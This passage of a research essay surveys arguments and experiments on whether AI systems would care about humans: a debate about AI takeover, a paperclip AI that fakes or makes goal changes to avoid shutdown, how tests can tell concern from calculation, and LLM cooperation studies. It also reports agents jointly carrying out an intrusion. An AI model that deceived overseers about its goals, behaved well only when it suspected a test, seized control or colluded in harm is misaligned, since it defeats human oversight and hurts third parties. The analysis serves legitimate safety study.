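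Christiano answers that ordinary people trying to help a weaker species would notice if it hated their help, and would try something else. They would not need a perfect theory of its interests to avoid killing it. Soares worries more about creatures that accept each step and end up in a state they would never have chosen at the start. But the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to alter existing humans rather than kill them.

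Oliver Habryka, another participant, doubts that the concern would survive reflection. He thinks a wiser AI might give up on satisfying existing creatures' preferences, as many people have stopped trying to please harvest gods. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks this implies that humans, after enough thought, would also choose to end human life to use the resources elsewhere, which he finds implausible.

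Competition could also eliminate slight kindness. If AI systems build successors for many generations, those that devote even a few resources to humans might be outcompeted. Greenblatt replies that a kind AI could gain power first and help people later. He accepts that this fails if an all-out race means that protecting people takes too many resources, for example because AI systems heat the planet so much that everyone needs elaborate shelters.

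Christiano and Soares agree that good values don't arise automatically and that people should avoid an AI takeover. They disagree mainly about how specific an AI's concern for humans would have to be. Soares thinks that only a very particular kind of concern would make an AI's help go well for humans, while Christiano thinks that many kinds would at least let them live. Each has the better argument about the outcome he considers, since an outcome that humans would choose for themselves is much more specific than one in which they survive. Even survival would depend on how much the AI had to give up for it, as it did in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

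### Changing goals to win trust

Fox expected a powerful AI to protect its goals from change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an AI that would deliberately change its own goals. Their paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers will probably switch it off and won't believe a promise to look after them. It alters itself to value their wishes as much as paperclips because it expects to make more paperclips as a result. Later it gives some weight to humanity in general too.

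Here self-interest raises w above zero, and the concern for others is real. According to Miller and colleagues, this usually requires that the AI expects the change to serve its old goals, that it cares how others treat it, and that others can at least partly observe its goals.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI will make 100 units of paperclips if it survives with its old goal, and 50 if it survives after changing its goal to give half the weight to people. Humans let it survive 20 percent of the time if they think it cares only about paperclips, and 90 percent of the time if they think it cares about them. If humans can see its goals, it expects 20 units by keeping its old goal and 45 by changing. If it can pretend to change and fool them with probability f, it expects 20 + 70f units by pretending, so it will pretend whenever f exceeds about 0.36. If nobody can switch it off,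 it expects 100 units by keeping its old goal and has no reason to change. Miller and colleagues accept that this reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that dominates its surroundings.

An AI could also cheat by really changing its goal but hiding a program that would later restore the old one. After the change, it would not want the old goal back, so it would search itself for such a program. Humans would also have to worry about the program, and the more they worried, the less the AI would gain by changing its goal.

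Such an AI also wouldn't necessarily make itself honest in everything, because it would keep the ability to deceive where that was useful. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they can't tell which it is, they only raid the fields. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and it loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows the AI is a liar, attackers can't learn the castle's strength from what it says, so it loses only some crops.

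An AI that comes to care about others through one bargain may also give up that concern in a later one. In another example, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker each agree to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war. Both give in and adopt its goals because the additional thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so the original paperclip maker now hates paperclips. An AI that had learned to value humans could stop valuing them in the same way to win a stronger ally. As a safeguard, Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI accept a new goal only if the change also looks good by all its earlier goals. If one of those goals included human welfare, the safeguard would protect humans too.

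Intense competition makes these changes more extreme. Suppose many AIs with the same technology need the same scarce resources, any AI that falls slightly behind dies, and they can't agree to limit the competition. Each then has to value being a good ally or a frightening enemy slightly more than its rivals do. Eventually almost nothing remains of their original goals, and they may all want nearly the same things. The same pressure would wear away any concern for humans that designers had built in, unless humans were still worth having as allies.

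### Learning from cooperative treatment

If AI systems learn from how people treat them, good treatment might teach them to care about others. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* proposes that humans raise AI in a way that supports its autonomy. They would guide it closely at first, then gradually let it make more decisions, starting in limited areas, and they would negotiate with it rather than dictate. Developers would include an AI's preferences in its training rewards and discuss updates with it. They would also train later models on conversations in which people treated current models cooperatively.

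The proposal's goal is a Berge equilibrium, in which each player does whatever is best for the other. In the prisoner's dilemma both players would then cooperate, since each one's cooperation always gives the other a higher payoff. The proposal assumes this mutual concern and doesn't explain where it comes from. It also requires each side to know what the other wants, to believe that the other is trying to provide it, and to be able to detect and punish defection. Because of the last requirement, humans would again be unprotected against an AI they couldn't punish. For that case the proposal relies on AI systems developing moral norms of their own.

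Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can simply raise an AI like a child, because upbringing affects children through the particular brains they have. Another kind of mind could draw different lessons from the same kindness. It might learn to return favours, which would protect people only while they had favours to give, or it might learn that generous people are easy to exploit. Still, present models are trained on human examples, so they might respond to good treatment more like people than an arbitrary mind would. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* predicts that AI systems raised like children will deceive less and make better decisions in situations their training didn't cover, but acknowledges that researchers still have to test this.

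### Telling concern from calculation

An AI that cares about people and one that cooperates only for gain will behave alike as long as cooperation is in their interest. They should differ when they can gain by exploiting someone without risk. For a clear test, the AI must believe that nobody will find out, that the victim can neither punish nor reward it, and that its choice won't affect how anyone treats its copies. It must also want what it would gain.

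Researchers could estimate w by varying the gain. If an AI can gain 5 points by making someone else lose 10, it will refuse only if its w exceeds 0.5. If it also refuses when it could gain 9 points, its w exceeds 0.9, assuming it refuses out of concern.

An AI might instead refuse because it follows a rule against stealing or breaking promises, as a constrained maximiser would. Researchers could distinguish this from concern by letting the AI prevent harm at some loss to itself when it has promised nothing and no rule requires it to act. They could also make cooperation useless to the other party, as in the stag hunt with a defector. An agent that cared about the other party would then stop cooperating, while one committed to cooperation for its own sake might continue.

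The main difficulty is convincing the AI that it can safely exploit others. Suppose it would gain 5 points by exploiting someone but lose 100 if the opportunity turned out to be a test. A purely selfish AI would then hold back whenever it thought the chance of a test was above about 5 percent. Restraint is therefore only weak evidence that w is high, though exploitation would be strong evidence that it is low. Small experiments also can't offer the largest temptation, the chance to take control from humans permanently. An AI with a w of 0.1 might pass every test with small stakes and still take that chance.

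## How AI agents behave in cooperation experiments

Researchers have had language models play many of the games described so far, usually by stating the rules in a prompt and asking for a move. The models play for points they can't spend, so their choices are weak evidence of greed or kindness. But the experiments can test part of what Hall and Waser claimed, that agents which think further ahead will see why they should cooperate.

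### Giving with and without reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares models that answer immediately with models trained to reason first. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and can either keep them or give them to a partner, who receives 200. These amounts are the same whatever the partner does, so a player should give if w, the weight it puts on the partner's points relative to its own, is above 1/2.

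In the public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them in a common pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. Each contribution returns 50 points to every player, so the contributor loses 50 and the other three gain 150 in total. A w above 1/3 is therefore enough to make contributing worthwhile. In the dictator game, the model decides how to split 100 points with a partner who has no say. Each model played each game 100 times, and the table gives the results in percent.

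| Model | Gave in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good | Average share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 | 50 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96 | 93 | 32 |

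The reasoning model gave less in every comparison. But Claude cooperated more than 90% of the time when it reasoned, and DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning. Something besides reasoning must account for much of the variation. The models are also old, and the two models in a pair may differ in more than their reasoning.

A second experiment avoided the last problem by using GPT-4o throughout. The model contributed to the public good 96 percent of the time when it answered directly and 33 percent when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced its contributions by about 58 percent. In one example, the last step of its reasoning was to consider uncertainty and secure its own interest, although the prompt had not told it to maximise its points.

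A player that wants only points does best in a single round by keeping them, so the reasoning models weren't making a mistake if points were all they wanted. The results count against the idea that careful thought alone makes an agent care about its partners. They don't refute Hall, whose argument was about repeated dealings.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mixture of GPT-4o and o1. Groups of only o1 contributed about 20 percent of the time and earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from contributions that it often didn't match. As the rounds went on in these groups, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 somewhat more. With two of each, the contribution rate started at 57.5 percent and ended below 50 percent.

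The reasoning model, o1, did better than its partners but worse than it could have done in a group without reasoning models. This is the usual outcome of a social dilemma, and reasoning didn't help o1 avoid it. However, o1 wasn't told in advance that the game would be repeated, only that future interactions were uncertain, so it had little reason to plan for later rounds.

### Tournaments with a known chance of meeting again

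In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most tournaments had 24 players: two copies each of two language models and ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt gave each model the rules, the moves so far, the chance that the match would end after each round, and the instruction to maximise its total score.

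The table shows how often the two newer models cooperated at different values of m, the continuation probability.

| Chance of another round (m) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85 percent | 88 percent |
| 0.75 | 77 percent | 87 percent |
| 0.25 | 2 percent | 96 percent |

A selfish player would cooperate against grim trigger only if m was at least 0.5, and against tit-for-tat only if it was at least 2/3. Gemini cooperated most of the time above both thresholds and hardly ever below them. Its cooperation was conditional, as the theory predicts, and stopped when the future became too short to make it worthwhile. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperating served its stated goal least. That would have been better for its partners, but it can't have come from calculating its own score correctly.

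After each of the first four phases of a tournament, successful players multiplied. A strategy with N copies, an average score of F per move and a field averaging F̄ went into the next phase with roughly

N × (F/F̄)²

copies, rounded to a whole number. At an m of 0.25, Gemini went from two copies to 16 by the fifth phase, while GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third. Selection removed the more cooperative model because it kept cooperating with players that exploited it.

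In the tournament with the newer models, the number of copies of each strategy didn't change when m was 0.75. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that cooperation and exploitation were balanced there. Rounding may be a simpler explanation, since a strategy with two copies has to score about 12 percent above average to gain a third copy.

The players in the last tournament were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, a program that estimated its opponents' strategies, and a player that moved at random. With m at 0.9, all three models cooperated more than 92 percent of the time. Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation after a partner had exploited it, but it still ended with five copies, compared with three for GPT-4o mini.

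The models also wrote nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves, many of which mentioned the length of the game or included a guess about the opponent's strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros take these as evidence that the models reasoned their way to their choices. The change in Gemini's play is better evidence, because a model can write a sensible explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer. But Gemini's training data may have included the idea that short games favour defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so some of the differences in survival could be luck.

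Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared people with 12 models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, ten of the models cooperated in at least 73 percent of rounds and the other two in at most 7 percent. People in comparable studies cooperate in 20 to 50 percent. Bin Tareaf cites *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), by Elif Akata and colleagues, among earlier studies in which models played differently from people.

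The models resembled people more at the start of a game than at the end. In a ten-round public goods game, people typically contribute about half their points at first and less later. Eight of the 11 models with enough data started close to the human level, but only one reduced its contributions over time, and seven increased them. An agent that grows more generous during a game could be a pleasant partner, but it would be a poor guide to how a group of people would behave.

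### Punishing unfairness and judging reputations

Several arguments for cooperation rely on someone being willing to punish cheats. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 simulated participants, run on four language models, with 1,159 adults. Each participant saw one person divide 30 points with another, and could then give up as many as nine of their own ten points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

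The models punished more often than people did and were less sensitive to how many points punishing took. Their punishment jumped when the division changed from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed high as the division became more unequal, while people's punishment rose more gradually. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to the number of points required than the other two, and GPT-3.5 punished more as that number rose.

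Asking models to report their emotions also made them punish more, which shows that the wording of an experiment can affect how strictly a model enforces fairness. It doesn't establish that the models felt anything, since mentioning anger in a prompt could make punishment a more likely continuation.

Li and Shirado found that reasoning could weaken enforcement. When one player took points from another, GPT-4o gave up six imaginary points to punish the thief 98 percent of the time, while o1, a reasoning model, did so 59 percent of the time. The pattern didn't hold in every model family. Some optimists hope that AI systems will protect people by punishing other AIs, but to do that they would have to punish even when they had a lot to lose, which this experiment didn't test.

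Reputation also requires observers to agree about who has behaved well. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) examined how models judge people who help or refuse to help someone with a good or bad reputation. Nearly all the models approved of helping someone with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing, but they disagreed about how to judge helping or refusing someone with a bad reputation. A person who refused to help a known cheat could therefore keep a good reputation with one model and lose it with another.

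### Altruism in a simulated city

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, put 225 agents in a simulated city with nine blocks, each with room for 50. When a share ρ of a block's places is taken, each resident gets 2ρ if ρ is at most 0.5, and 1.5 − ρ if it is higher. Everyone gets the maximum of 1 if each block has 25 residents. Residents get more in a block that is above half full than in one that is equally far below.

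Suppose one block has 30 residents, who get 0.9 each, and another has 20, who get 0.8 each. An agent that moves from the emptier block to the fuller one gains 0.08, while everyone else in the two blocks loses 1.36 in total. An agent that moves the other way loses 0.06, while the others gain 1.38 in total.

Populations run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all reached the ideal arrangement. Between 31 and 54 percent of their recorded actions were altruistic, meaning they raised the city's total without benefiting the agent that took them. Populations run on o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B took almost no such actions and ended with 86 to 93 percent of the best possible total.

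A public message board raised the altruistic share from 0 to 23 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3 to 2.7 percent for o1-mini, but the share stayed at zero for o3-mini. Li, Jia and Zhao conclude that some models are altruistic by nature and others are egoists that respond to social norms.

That conclusion is too strong, because the instructions told every agent to consider both its own welfare and the city's. The sacrifice was also small. In the example, the others gain 23 times what the mover loses, so a w of about 0.04 would justify moving. Even a selfish agent might move if it expected others to help even out the blocks, because it would eventually get 1 instead of 0.9. Nobody can gain by moving once the blocks are even, so in this respect the city is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

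DeepSeek-R1 was among the most altruistic models in the city, although it never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma or public goods game. The smaller sacrifice or the instruction to consider the city could explain the difference. But a fixed w can't explain all of R1's behaviour. In the dictator game, it gave away 28 percent of its points, whereas a player with any w below 1 would keep everything. It may have been following ideas about fair sharing that depended on the situation.

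### Changing generosity inside a model

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal computations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, because a model's answers alone can't show what produces its giving. In a dictator game, the model offered its partner 46 percent of the money, compared with an average of about 28 percent for people.

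Zhang and colleagues began with two prompts that were identical except that one called the model a "generous" decision maker and the other a "selfish" one. The model gave 49 percent under the first and 22 percent under the second. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features, to find which features differed between the prompts. They kept 2,048 features that differed consistently across nine pairs of prompts.

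Next they ran the model on the generous prompt but replaced some of these features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing 328 features that were relatively more active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing a similar number that were relatively more active in quicker judgements lowered it by 1 point. The reverse swap raised giving under the selfish prompt. So the features that mattered most were linked to reasoning, but they could make the model more or less generous. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning always makes a model more selfish.

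They also combined the differences into a single direction, f, which they could add to the model's internal activity, h:

h′ = h + αf.

A positive α makes the model give more and a negative one makes it give less, even when the prompt mentions neither generosity nor selfishness. The same direction worked in other games. In a trust game, where an investor hands over money in the hope that the recipient will return some of it, the model invested 16 percent normally, 43 percent with α at 1, and 3 percent with α at −1. Changing α had almost no effect on the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it wasn't just making all numbers larger or smaller.

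These features caused changes in giving across several games, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But they may represent how to play a generous or selfish character, since the researchers used such characters to find them. Some of the features promoted words such as "split" and "equal", and increasing α moved the dictator's gifts towards an equal division rather than towards giving everything away. That looks more like a rule for sharing money than concern for the recipient. Giving in the trust game could also be self-interested, because an investor can profit from it.

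The method could eventually let researchers check whether the same internal pattern produces both a model's kind words and its kind conduct. This would help with the problem, described in the previous section, that it is easy to train a model to speak kindly without training it to act kindly. The method also shows that generosity in a model can be fragile, because anyone who controls the weights can reduce it as easily as increase it.

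### Friends, relatives and strangers

No one appears to have soundly tested yet whether language models give less to strangers than to relatives or friends. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) describes the closest experiment, in which Lorè and colleagues presented the prisoner's dilemma through four stories. GPT-4 cooperated as much as possible when the players were friends, and as little as possible when they were chief executives, industry leaders or colleagues.

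This resembles social discounting, but the players' goals also differed between the stories. The friends were trying to reach a compromise, while the colleagues were competing for a promotion. GPT-4 could have been responding to those goals instead of how close the players were.

A better test would keep the story fixed and change only the recipient's place on a list ranked by closeness, as Jones and Rachlin did with people. Researchers would also have to decide who counts as close to a model. If the model plays a person with a sister and a distant acquaintance, it may favour the sister because people do so in the texts it learned from. To measure the model's own tendency, researchers might compare how much it would give up for a user it has worked with for months and for a new user, or for a copy of itself and for an unrelated model. The experiments on favouritism towards AI cover part of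 the second comparison, but they don't measure how much a model would give up.

### Memory, prompts and pretend stakes

Language models are trained on text about most of these games, including how people play them and what theorists recommend. Bin Tareaf tested for the influence of this text by changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer was no longer the best one. In the usual ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In the altered version, a player who refused an offer got 40 points, so it should have refused any offer below 40.

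Refusing an offer gave a model 40 points, but only one of the 12 models, a small one trained to reason, used 40 as its cutoff for accepting. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. People in the ordinary game are often said to refuse offers below about a third of the total, and Qwen3-32B seems to have applied that cutoff here, even though it would have received more points by refusing 33 and 37.

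Qwen3-32B made a similar mistake in a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating was always better for the player. It cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in the last round 32 percent of the time. Defecting lost it points here, though it is the standard advice for the last round of the usual game.

Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the payoffs. Listing the two possible moves in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 points. These were small models, and larger ones may be less sensitive to such changes, but a result from one prompt and one model isn't good evidence about AI agents in general.

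Assigning a model a character also has a large effect. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in trust games. Telling a model to act as a selfish or unselfish player changed its choices more than switching to another model or game did. In such cases, much of the selfishness or generosity that the experiment measures comes from the prompt.

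Points also have no value to a model unless they serve a goal it has. When a prompt tells the model to maximise its score, the experiment measures how well it pursues that goal. When the prompt gives no goal, the model has to guess what kind of player it should be, and it loses nothing by guessing that it should be a generous one.

Li and Shirado suggest that training with human feedback taught models to be cooperative. If so, the models' generosity comes from human generosity, or at least from what people approve of. That could be good for the people who deal with them, but it doesn't derive cooperation from self-interest. It also gives little reason to expect kindness from Thompson's paperclip maker, which would have learned no such habits.

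### Designs that avoid some of these problems

The simplest improvement is to use unfamiliar payoffs. Researchers can offer the same choices under several payoff schemes and see whether the model's behaviour changes when its interests do. Bin Tareaf had to fix the offers in the ultimatum game because, when models made the offers themselves, seven of the nine models never faced one between 30 and 40 points, the only range that could show whether a model was relying on memory or calculation.

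Agents trained from scratch avoid the problem of memory. Waibel's robots, for example, were not trained on any text about kinship or altruism. Bin Tareaf included a simple program that becomes more likely to repeat moves that have earned high rewards. It cooperated in 42 percent of rounds in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which was within the human range, while every language model fell outside that range. An experiment with such agents could make one side gradually stronger and test whether it kept cooperating after it no longer needed to. The result might not apply to language models, though, because these agents would be much simpler.

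Researchers could also replace points with something the agent needs for its task, such as computing time. Giving some away would then make the agent less likely to finish its work, although the agent might still suspect a test.

### Cooperation that harmed an outsider

Agents that run on the same model may find it easy to cooperate with each other. In another of Bin Tareaf's experiments, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each tried to pick the same name as its partner from a list of ten. With five of the models, all of the first 20 pairs matched, whereas random guessing would have produced about two matches. The agents had all seen the names in the same order. When each saw a different order, they took longer but still settled on the same name, apparently because their shared training made them favour it.

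Shared habits like these could help agents work together on almost anything, including something harmful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents under test had worked together the month before in an intrusion that harmed an outside company. The incident shows that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale without the benevolence towards third parties that would have made them stop, though one incident can't show how often this would happen.
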